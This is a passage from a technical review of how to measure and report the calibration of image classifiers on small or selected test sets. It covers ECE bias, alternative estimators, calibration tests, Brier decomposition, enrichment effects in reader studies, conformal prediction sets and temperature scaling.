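Suppose the 100 images are a random sample from the population. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 0.77 and 100 images is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 100) = 0.042

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 points, so the network's accuracy in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 85%. The near-perfect match between its confidence and accuracy is therefore compatible with an average calibration gap of anywhere from zero to about 8 points in either direction. A test on 100 images would miss a real gap of 5 points nearly four times out of five.

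Adding participants doesn't make the estimate of the model's calibration more precise. If 500 people judge the same 100 pictures, the researchers learn a lot about people, but they still have only 100 model predictions to score as right or wrong.

Chance also inflates ECE. Chance deviations tend to cancel in a simple average gap, but they add up in ECE because it takes the absolute value of every gap. The table gives the average ECE on 100 random images for a model that is perfectly calibrated in the population and whose confidences all lie near 0.77.

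| Bins | Images in each | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 |

With ten bins, the perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.11, the same as the ECE of the model in the 0.95 and 0.59 example. But that example has only two bins, and a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would average about 0.04. An ECE of 0.11 is therefore good evidence of miscalibration in the two-bin example, though it is ordinary noise in the ten-bin case.

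Roelofs and colleagues found this bias in a realistic setting. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed the same pattern as those of a 110-layer network on small photographs, and drew a million samples. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. For badly calibrated models, ECE can instead underestimate the error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin cancel out.

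The bias can also distort comparisons between models on the same images. Chance deviations are larger when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 100%. With ten images in a bin, the average gap between a perfectly calibrated model's confidence and its accuracy is 0.12 at a confidence of 0.59, but 0.06 at 0.95. A more accurate model can therefore get a lower ECE without being better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, ECE changed almost linearly with classification error, and whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins.

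### Estimators that reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to put the same number of pictures in every bin. Networks tend to be very confident, so equal-width bins often leave most pictures in the top bin and few in the others. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins gave less biased estimates for every binning method. However, an equal-count bin may have to cover a wide range of confidence to include enough pictures. If few pictures have low confidence, one bin might run from 0.3 to 0.7, and overconfidence on some of its pictures can cancel out underconfidence on others.

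Choosing the number of bins is harder. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number of bins that minimises it. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample but also depends on the spread of the confidences and on the true calibration curve, which the researcher is trying to find.

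Their own method uses the data to set the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as accuracy doesn't fall from any bin to the next. They reason that a sensible model should not become less accurate as its confidence rises, so a dip probably means the bins are too small. The researchers then compared which recalibration method ranked best under each measure for ten networks. Standard ECE led to the same choice as a more careful reference estimate for three networks, and the new measure did so for seven.

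Another remedy is to subtract the expected noise, which is easiest with squared gaps. In a bin of n_b pictures with accuracy a, the correction is a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1). For the 0.95 and 0.59 example, the average squared gap is 0.0121 and the average correction is 0.0035, which leaves 0.0086, equivalent to a typical gap of 9 points instead of 11. With ten bins of ten, the correction removes all of the perfectly calibrated model's bias on average, but individual estimates still scatter around zero and can be negative. Roelofs and colleagues found that this correction worked better for perfectly calibrated models and the rising-accuracy rule worked better for miscalibrated ones, which is hard to apply before you know which kind of model you have.

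A tiny change in confidence can move a picture into a different bin and change ECE sharply. Suppose a model shows 0.77 on every picture and is right on 77 of 100, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence rises by 0.001 on the right answers and falls by 0.001 on the wrong ones, and there is a bin edge at 0.77, then one bin is always right, the other is always wrong, and ECE jumps to 0.35. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) describes a more stable measure called the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.001.

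Kernel estimators avoid bin edges by comparing each confidence with a weighted average of the outcomes for pictures with similar confidences, where closer ones get more weight. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off, so its role is similar to that of bin width. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) describes these estimators as still highly sensitive to bandwidth, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* notes that the best settings for finite data remain unclear.

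A popular version, smooth ECE, chooses the bandwidth automatically, in proportion to the calibration error itself, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 to make its results more comparable with ordinary ECE. Smooth ECE values from different papers may therefore measure different things.

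In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) restate the result that no estimator of the true calibration error can be accurate for all possible models, however large the sample. This is because the true curve could vary between any two observed confidences. Their alternative, rankECE, needs no bins or bandwidth. It sorts the pictures by confidence, takes outcome minus confidence for each (with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, adds up the products and divides by the number of pictures. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. If it is overconfident by 11 points in some region, neighbours there share that gap, and their products average 0.11², or 0.0121. Underconfidence by 11 points gives the same positive value, so overconfidence in one region doesn't cancel underconfidence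 in another.

On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is close to that error unless the calibration curve is very irregular. With a small sample, however, a single estimate can be far from the average. Under the paper's guarantee, an estimate from n images is within √(81 ln 40 / 32n) of its average with 95% probability. For 100 images that limit is 0.31, while the quantity being measured in the example is only 0.012. The typical error would be about 0.017, which is far below the guaranteed limit but still larger than the quantity itself.

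**Cross-validation.** In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error on pictures not used to fit the calibration curve. They split the data into five parts, fit a recalibration rule on four, and use it to classify each confidence in the fifth as too high or too low. They score confidence minus outcome for those classified as too high, and outcome minus confidence for those classified as too low. In the 0.95 and 0.59 example, a rule that gets both directions right gives 0.11. A rule that wrongly classifies 0.59 as too high gives (0.11 − 0.11)/2, or zero. On average, a poor rule can only lower the estimate, so the method gives a cautious lower limit. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ECE cannot.

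Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on cases where the true calibration error was known. To create these cases, they took the predictions of 176 real two-category classifiers, fitted a separate model of how often each prediction should come true, and generated new outcomes from that model. For ordinary calibration error, based on absolute gaps, most estimators that were fitted and scored on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-validated ones. However, the default version of the new method only matched the accuracy of plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins.

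The smallest test set in that comparison had 915 cases, and the data were tables rather than images. For a large test set, the results are a good reason to prefer equal-count bins or cross-validation, but they don't show which method to use with 100 pictures, where each recalibration rule would have only 80 to learn from. With so few pictures, it seems most sensible to use a few equal-count bins and explicitly allow for noise.

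### Intervals and tests

One way to estimate the noise is the bootstrap, which involves drawing 100 pictures at random from the 100, allowing repeats, recomputing the measure, and doing this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval. This works well for mean confidence minus accuracy, but the interval for ECE is biased upward, as ECE itself is. Since ECE is almost never exactly zero, an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

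Consistency resampling is a better way to answer that question. As Lane describes it, the method draws confidences from the data but generates outcomes from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, a picture with a confidence of 0.8 is counted as right with 80% probability. Repeating this shows how ECE, or each point on the reliability diagram, would vary if the model were perfectly calibrated. For a bin of ten pictures at 0.77, the 95% band runs from 5 to 10 right answers, so any accuracy from 50% to 100% is consistent with perfect calibration.

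Formal tests compress this comparison into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model were calibrated. Spiegelhalter's test needs no bins. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for confidence,

z = Σ(y − c)(1 − 2c) / √[Σ(1 − 2c)² c(1 − c)]

Values beyond about 2 in either direction are evidence against calibration. In the 0.95 and 0.59 example, the numerator is 4.95 − 0.99 = 3.96, the denominator is 1.52, and z is 2.6. Other tests applied to the same 100 answers give quite different results:

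| Test | What it compares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | Mean confidence with accuracy | 1.0 |
| Cumulative | Largest running total of outcome minus confidence, in order of confidence | about 0.30 |
| Spiegelhalter | Weighted sum of outcome minus confidence | 0.009 |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | Squared gap in each bin, relative to its expected noise | about 0.001 |

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test does best here partly because its bins coincide with the two real groups, which wouldn't normally happen. Spiegelhalter's test weights each gap between confidence and accuracy by how far the confidence is from 0.5, so it can miss gaps that cancel out. If a model is right on 46 of 50 pictures at 0.95 and on 37 of 50 at 0.65, it is 3 points overconfident in one group and 9 points underconfident in the other, but z is zero. Lane also cites an experiment in which Spiegelhalter's test was less sensitive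 than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to deliberately spoiled probabilities. The cumulative test avoids arbitrary settings, which is attractive for regulation, but it was the weakest of the three tests in this example.

Chatterjee and Barber offer a test with a guaranteed error rate at any sample size, but on 100 images it can detect only large miscalibration. For confidences like those in the example, rankECE would have to exceed about 0.09, which corresponds to confidences that are off by 30 points at every level.

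Guidance on calibration tests conflicts. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* recommends a calibration plot "and/or" the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call that test outdated. They object to calibration tests in general because researchers with small samples present a non-significant result as proof of good calibration, while a huge sample makes trivial gaps significant. A p-value also doesn't measure the size or direction of the miscalibration. For sets of 100 images, the serious danger is mistaking a non-significant result for good calibration, and the plot is the better choice.

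Van Calster and colleagues describe a more economical summary, the calibration slope and intercept. It fits a straight line between confidence and accuracy on the log-odds scale:

logit(chance of being right) = intercept + slope × logit(confidence)

A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the confidences are too spread out. In the example, the slope is 0.31, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.7, so 100 pictures are enough to rule out a slope of 1. Fitting two numbers uses the data more efficiently than estimating ten separate bins, although a straight line can miss a curve that bends both ways.

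The calibration slope does not show whether predictions are too high or too low on average, so the average must be checked as well. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. The slope was 0.93, with an interval that included 1, so the spread of the estimates was about right. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so the estimates were too low overall.

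### How many images are enough

None of these methods adds information to a small set. The calculations below apply the standard error formula to a model that is right on 77% of images.

| Aim | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the average gap to within 5 points | about 270 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point average gap | about 560 |
| Estimate accuracy in each of ten bins to within 10 points | about 680 |
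| Estimate the average gap to within 2 points | about 1,700 |

Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category, and note that more specific calculations now exist. For confidence calibration, the rarer outcome is usually a wrong answer. A model that is right on 77 of 100 images makes only 23 errors, and at that accuracy it would take about 435 images to get 100 errors. Testing a more accurate model takes more images, about 2,000 at 95% accuracy.

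### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. The refinement loss described earlier can itself be split in two, which gives the form that weather forecasters have long used:

Brier score = calibration loss − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration loss is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is how far accuracy at each level is from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. A model that shows its overall accuracy as its confidence on every picture gets this score.

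| Confidence shown | Calibration loss | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.59 | 0.0121 | 0.0049 | 0.1771 | 0.1843 |
| Corrected to 0.84 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.1771 | 0.1722 |
| 0.77 on every picture | 0 | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.1771 |

The original model scores worse than one that always shows a confidence of 0.77. Its confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but its miscalibration hurts the score more than that information helps.

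Uncertainty makes up most of every score in the table, and it depends on how hard the pictures are. A Brier score of 0.18 would be poor on an easy set and good on one where the model is right half the time, so the score is mainly useful for comparing models on the same images. The three-way split also has the grouping problem described earlier. As Lane notes, if no two pictures share a confidence, resolution and uncertainty cancel, and the "calibration loss" is the whole score.

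Even so, Lane recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score alongside binned or kernel measures when there are few samples. Lane cites a comparison of several measures in which only the root Brier score and the largest cumulative deviation kept consistent values as the amount of data changed.

### When the measures disagree

The study of blistering mouth diseases by Abou-Bakr and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 each gave a probability for each of four diseases in 200 cases. The researchers computed ECE with five equal-width bins and obtained intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples.

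| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 86.0% | 6.0 points (1.7 to 10.3) |
| Brier score, averaged over the four diseases | 0.047 | 0.056 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.002) |
| Brier score, first answer only | 0.104 | 0.109 | −0.005 (−0.027 to 0.015) |
| ECE | 0.251 | 0.083 | 0.168 (0.112 to 0.210) |

Claude had the better Brier scores, but both intervals for the difference include zero. Gemini had the better ECE, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Some of Gemini's ECE of 0.083 may be noise, since a perfectly calibrated model with Gemini's accuracy and 40 cases in each of five bins would average about 0.04.

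Gemini was clearly better calibrated than Claude on these cases. Abou-Bakr and colleagues conclude that calibration was "metric-dependent" and that neither model was uniformly better calibrated, but this gives the Brier score too much weight as a measure of calibration. Claude's small lead on that score comes from being right more often. If Claude had stated its accuracy, 92%, on every case, its first-answer Brier score would have been 0.074, well below the actual 0.104. If Gemini had stated its accuracy, 86%, every time, it would have scored 0.120, worse than its actual 0.109. At least 0.063 of Claude's 0.104 is calibration loss, because the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the square of the average gap (0.251²).

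Claude's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did. The models also labelled each answer as low, moderate or high confidence, and 14 of Claude's 16 errors were among the 18 answers it labelled low. Gemini used only the moderate and high labels, and it labelled 8 of its 28 errors high. The AUROC calculated from these counts is about 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. A doctor who takes the percentages at face value would do better with Gemini's, but one who has learned that Claude's "moderate" answers are nearly always right would do better with Claude's.

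### What to report

Researchers who report calibration on a selected set should first say whether they are describing only those images or also making a claim about others. "Mean confidence was 0.769 and accuracy 0.77 on these 100 images" is complete as a description of the set. If researchers write "the model is calibrated", they are also making a claim about other images, so they need to give an interval and explain how they chose the set. One item on the imaging checklist is a diagram of how many images there were before and after each exclusion, which covers part of that explanation.

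Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration plots with confidence intervals as the key tool, and also recommend plotting how the probabilities are distributed. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* calls for a calibration plot, or for measures such as the Brier score, slope and intercept. For a set of 100 images, the plot should show how many are in each bin, because a point based on four images otherwise looks the same as one based on forty.

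An ECE should be reported with the number and type of bins, and with the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences and bins. An ECE of 0.11 does not suggest miscalibration if a perfectly calibrated model would also average 0.11. The signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy should be reported too, to show the direction of any overall error, along with AUROC, to show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

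The model's confidence on each image and whether its answer was right are the most useful data to publish, and the easiest. Van Calster and colleagues published the equivalent data for all 894 women in their example. For a set of 100 images, a table of 100 rows is enough for anyone to redo the calculation with other bins or a better estimator.

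## How the choice of images changes calibration

Calibration measured on a selected set of images may not hold in the population, depending on how the researchers picked the images. A model that is perfectly calibrated in the population can be badly calibrated on a hand-picked set, and a badly calibrated model can appear well calibrated on one.

### The selection formula

Take a model that is perfectly calibrated in the population, and N images on which its confidence is c. It is right on cN of them and wrong on (1 − c)N. Suppose the researchers keep each correctly classified image with probability s1 and each wrongly classified one with probability s0. At this confidence the selected set will contain about c × s1 × N right answers and (1 − c) × s0 × N wrong ones, so

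P(correct | c, selected) = c × s1 / [c × s1 + (1 − c) × s0]

If s1 equals s0, they cancel and the result is c. Picking images at random makes them equal, apart from chance variation, and so does picking images by the model's confidence alone. For example, if researchers keep every image with confidence below 0.8 and one in ten above it, right and wrong answers at any given confidence are equally likely to be kept, so answers given with 0.9 confidence are still right 90% of the time.

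A model that is calibrated only on average can become miscalibrated when researchers choose images by confidence. In the earlier example with confidences of 0.95 and 0.59, the averages match, but the model is overconfident if the researchers keep only the images at 0.95. Choosing by confidence can also change discrimination. If all the chosen images have the same confidence, AUROC is 0.50, whatever it was on the full set.

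The formula is easier to use with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Selection multiplies the odds by s1/s0. For a calibrated model, the odds at a confidence of 0.9 are 9 to 1. If the researchers keep every error and one in nine correct answers, the odds become 1 to 1, and the model's accuracy at that confidence falls to 0.5. The table shows the formula's results for three ways of choosing images, all with a model that is calibrated in the population.

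| Stated confidence | Accuracy with every error and 1 in 9 correct answers | Accuracy with equal numbers right and wrong (77% right in the population) | Accuracy with every correct answer and half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14% | 31% | 75% |
| 0.77 | 27% | 50% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 97% | 99.5% |

Researchers studying over-reliance may want equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because an accurate model makes few errors for people to follow. But this selection makes the model overconfident at every level in the table. The last column could come from cleaning a set, if the researchers look for blurred or mislabelled pictures mainly among the model's errors. Such cleaning can hide real overconfidence. A model that is right on 80% of images at a confidence of 0.9 will look perfectly calibrated at that confidence once the researchers have removed five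 of every nine errors.

The values of s1 and s0 differ whenever the choice of images depends on something that predicts errors better than confidence alone does, even if researchers never look at the model's answers. In the earlier example of 50 daylight and night pictures, all with a confidence of 0.70, choosing only the night pictures keeps 13 of the 35 right answers and 12 of the 15 wrong ones. The formula then gives an accuracy of 52%.

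### Changing how common a disease is

The same algebra applies when researchers change the mix of categories. If 1% of a population has a disease and researchers want it in half of their images, they could keep every diseased image and one in 99 healthy ones. Among 990 images for which a calibrated model states a 10% chance of disease, 99 are diseased and 891 are healthy. The selected set keeps all 99 diseased images and 9 of the healthy ones, so 99 of 108, or about 92%, are diseased. To be calibrated on the selected set, the model would have to state about 92% for these images instead of 10%.

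Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the general correction. If m is the stated probability of disease, p the share of diseased cases in the population and q their share in the set, then

corrected probability = (q/p) × m / [(q/p) × m + ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) × (1 − m)]

This is the selection formula with "diseased" in place of "correct". Correcting for a move from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99.

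In the enriched set, the model is overconfident when it answers "healthy" and underconfident when it answers "diseased". When it estimates a 10% chance of disease, it answers "healthy" with 90% confidence, but that answer is right only 8% of the time. When it estimates a 60% chance, it answers "diseased" with 60% confidence, and that answer is right more than 99% of the time. These errors can partly cancel when averaged.

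The correction assumes that the images within each class stay typical, a condition statisticians call label shift. It fails if the researchers collect textbook cancers from a teaching archive, because these are easier to recognise than the cancers in a clinic. Tasche describes a partial check, which is to compare the AUROC for separating diseased from healthy cases in the set and in the population. Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a clear difference means that the assumption is wrong. Knowing the new share of disease is not enough by itself to determine the correction, since many corrections would produce the right average probability. For example, multiplying every probability by the same number would do so, but it can push some of them above 100%.

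Covariate shift is a different change, in which the mix of images changes but the chance of each label for a given image does not. Tasche calls it "rather benign in principle", because a model that gives the correct probability for each image will still do so after the shift. The night pictures are also a covariate shift, but they ruined the calibration of a model whose confidence was right only on average over day and night.

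Correcting for class frequency also leaves the model's original errors in place. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error stays the same size on the log-odds scale when the frequency changes, but can grow or shrink as a probability. For example, if a model gives a 10% probability of disease in the population when the true probability is 5%, it is off by 5 points. After correction for a set in which half the cases are diseased, it gives 92% when the true probability is 84%, and is off by 8 points. In the tests in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) on small photographs in ten categories, the network's probabilities were miscalibrated even with unchanged frequencies, so the method rescaled them as well as correcting for frequency.

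### Enriched reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of scans with and without a program's help. Researchers often have to enrich the set with positive scans, because if 1% of patients have the disease, 100 random scans will contain about one case. Sets can be heavily enriched. Among the studies of AI-assisted cancer diagnosis covered by *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, one set of chest X-rays had 75 positive images out of 421, another 147 out of 381 and another 118 out of 169.

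*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on programs that mark suspicious areas in scans. It permits researchers to add diseased cases to a test set, and also to add hard cases, which it calls a stress test. It warns that adding diseased cases biases the program's predictive values, such as the share of positive results that are correct, and that correcting this bias requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the study. Predictive values are a coarse form of calibration, with all the positive results in one group and all the negative results in another. The guidance also advises against adding cases according to the program's performance, which would deliberately make s1 and s0 differ in the selection formula.

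Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, followed the usual design. They took all 129 eligible cancers from one hospital's archive and 129 randomly chosen benign lesions, and told the six radiologists that the mix was about even. Without AI, the radiologists flagged 94.2% of the cancers and 36% of the benign lesions, so about 72% of the lesions they flagged were cancers. If they flagged cancers and benign lesions at the same rates in a clinic where 5% of lesions are cancers, about 12% of flagged lesions would be cancers.

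The program, made by a company that employs some of the paper's authors, tended to overestimate the chance of cancer at high scores. If the images within each class are typical, the overestimate would be larger in a clinic where a smaller share of lesions are malignant. For example, if 80% of lesions with a given score are malignant in the balanced set, only 31% of lesions with that score would be malignant in a clinic where 10% of all lesions are.

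Enrichment changes people's performance as well as the model's calibration. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice, bringing the share of cancers to about 1%. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were much more common.

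People may need feedback to adjust to a new mix of images. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for a type of immature blood cell changed their threshold to suit a new prevalence only when they got feedback. A team's result on an enriched set therefore combines a reader who is probably quicker to report disease than usual with a model whose probabilities fit a different mix. Correcting the model's probabilities afterwards can't show what the reader would have done in a clinic.

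### Hard and noisy images

Researchers often want images that people find hard, because advice can help little on easy ones. The effect on calibration depends on whether the model's confidence already reflects this difficulty. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on a group of images, and people find 20% of the images it gets right hard, and 50% of those it gets wrong. If only the hard images are kept, the model's accuracy at that confidence is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.05), or 78%. If people found the same share of both hard, accuracy would stay at 90%.

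There is some evidence that the same images are hard for people and classifiers. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, showed 132 people the same 256 photographs, 16 from each of 16 categories, at eight levels of visual noise. The classifier was often wrong on images where people had low confidence. Noise probably caused much of this overlap, because it makes images harder for both. The overlap isn't evidence that the classifier was miscalibrated, since its confidence may also have been low on those images.

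A model stays calibrated on noisy images only if its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues trained their classifiers further on images at all eight noise levels, so the classifiers could learn this. If a network hasn't been trained on a kind of noise, its confidence on those images is based only on what it learned from clean ones. Images with equally strong noise can therefore resemble one model's training data but not another's.

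### An experiment with prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of labels that is meant to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A model might answer "fox or dog" instead of "fox, 84%". Conformal prediction is a way of building such lists from any classifier, even one whose probabilities are miscalibrated. One common version works as follows:

1. Take a large number of labelled images that the model did not train on.
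2. For each image, add up the model's probabilities from the likeliest label down to the true one.
3. Find the total that is large enough for 95% of these images.
4. For a new image, list labels from the likeliest down until their probabilities reach that total.

The list is longer for images that are harder for the model to classify. The 95% guarantee is an average over images, and it holds only if the new images come from the same source as those in step 1. It can fail on a hand-picked set, as calibration can.

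Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether prediction sets help people label images. Each of 600 people recruited online labelled 16 ImageNet pictures, choosing from a thousand categories. A quarter of the participants got no advice. The others saw the network's first answer with its confidence, its ten most likely answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. Four of the pictures were ordinary. The other 12 had severe blur, snow or frost added, which made them unfamiliar to the network.

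| Images | Network alone | People without advice | With first answer | With ten answers | With prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 73% | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Unfamiliar | 52% | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |
| Hard unfamiliar, shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 0% | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard unfamiliar, longer sets (91 labels on average) | 10% | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On familiar images, prediction sets were no better than the simpler displays overall. They did better on hard familiar images when the sets were short (8 labels on average), with participants reaching 74% accuracy, compared with 56% for those who saw only the first answer. On easy unfamiliar images they did worse, with about 80% accuracy compared with 90%, although every set contained the right label. Their clearest advantage was on hard unfamiliar images, where the network's first answer was nearly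 always wrong, but even there, people shown the longer sets did no better than people with no advice.

Zhang and colleagues called a picture hard if the network gave its true label a probability below about 0.49. Among the hard pictures, every answer with a confidence above 0.49 must therefore be wrong, and among the easy ones, every answer with a confidence above 0.52 must be right. This comes close to sorting the pictures by whether the network answered correctly, which would destroy any model's calibration within each group. They attribute the poor results of the first-answer and ten-answer displays on hard unfamiliar images to a poorly calibrated model, but their sorting rule produces much of that miscalibration.

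The selection also narrowed the gap in the network's accuracy between ordinary and corrupted images. On the 25,000 ordinary images that the researchers chose from, the network was right 82% of the time, compared with 73% in the experiment. With the five kinds of corruption, it was right on about 43% of the same 25,000 images, compared with 52% in the experiment. Prediction sets contained the true label for about 80% of all the corrupted images but for 95% of those that participants saw. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings where the prediction sets still usually include the true label, but that isn't the normal setting for images with this much blur or frost.

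The overall ranking of the displays also depends on the mix of pictures. Participants with prediction sets got 66% right, ahead of 64% with ten answers and 63% with one. If nine pictures in ten had been familiar instead of one in four, the same results would put the ten-answer display first, at about 74%, and prediction sets at 72%. Each combination of familiarity, difficulty and list length also had only ten pictures, so the differences in the lower rows of the table could be partly due to the particular pictures used.

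### Temperature scaling and other corrections

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed accuracy. Temperature scaling, the most popular method for classifiers, divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that it can work from the probabilities alone, which is useful when a developer doesn't reveal the scores:

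new probability of category k = p_k^(1/T) / [p_1^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T)]

A temperature above 1 lowers a model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. If the model gives two categories probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 means taking their square roots, which are 0.975 and 0.224. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.81 and 0.19. With more categories, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. If the other 0.05 is spread evenly over five categories, the same temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.66.

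Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number. Like doubling the scores in the fox example, this leaves their order, and so the top answer, unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among methods that apply a linear formula to the scores, only temperature scaling never changes a model's answers. However, it can only raise confidence on every image or lower it on every image. In the 0.95 and 0.59 example, if there were two categories, a temperature of 2 would lower 0.95 to 0.81, close to the true 84%, but it would also lower 0.59 to 0.55, further from the true 70%.

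Researchers choose the T that minimises the average penalty on a fresh set of labelled images, usually with the same penalty used in training. If a two-category model gives 0.95 confidence on every image and is right on 81% of them, the best T is almost exactly 2.

More flexible methods can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data:

- **Platt scaling**, for two categories, multiplies the score by one fitted number and adds another.
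- **Matrix scaling** extends this to many categories by letting every score affect every other.
- **Histogram binning** replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that never goes down as confidence rises.

Guo and colleagues compared most of these on their 110-layer network with 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013, while matrix scaling raised it to 0.255. Matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters from 5,000 images. With ten categories, it had only 110 parameters and did almost as well as temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro report that later versions of matrix scaling, which constrain the parameters, can compete with temperature scaling.

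Isotonic regression can reduce discrimination. In *Harnessing Native-Resolution 2D Embeddings for Lung Cancer Classification*, it brought a cancer classifier's probabilities close to the observed frequencies, but the AUROC for separating patients with cancer from those without fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The paper attributes the drop to slight reordering of the cases. Isotonic regression also creates ties, because its step function gives many cases the same value.

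### Fitting and checking on the same images

A correction fitted to a set of images fits the chance variation in that set as well as the model's real error, so testing it on the same images makes it look better than it is. The extreme case is histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. ECE computed on the same images with the same bins is then exactly zero, however poorly calibrated the model was before. Suppose the model was already perfectly calibrated, with confidences near 0.77, and the researchers use ten bins of ten images. The corrected confidences will be wrong by about 11 points on average on new images, even though ECE on the original images is zero.

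Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it overstates calibration much less, but it can still fail badly on a small set. If the model makes no errors on the images used for fitting, raising its confidence always lowers the penalty, so the best temperature is zero, which means 100% confidence in every answer. A model that is right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of making no errors on 50 random images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that the correction can't make the model more confident.

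The simple remedy is to fit the calibration on some images and check it on others. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for colorectal cancer*, which used survey data rather than images, fitted Platt scaling and assessed calibration on the same validation cases, and therefore calls that part of its analysis exploratory. Reusing a test set can gradually cause the same problem, as developers learn what works on it. The FDA discourages reuse. Where it happens, the agency recommends a small fixed limit on how many times a case can be used, and a "firewall" between the test data and the developers.

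### Taking a correction from the set to the clinic

Checking calibration on separate images doesn't help if they come from the same unusual selection. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for training, calibration and testing all come from the same distribution, but a hand-picked set usually comes from a different one.

A two-category model that shows 0.9 confidence on every image and is right on 90% of images in the population is calibrated there. On a set made up of all its errors and one in nine of its correct answers, its accuracy is 50%. A temperature fitted on that set would grow without limit, and the confidence shown would approach 50% on every image. The adjusted model would pass a calibration check on other images chosen the same way. In use, it would still be right 90% of the time, but confidence near 50% would give users no reason to trust it.

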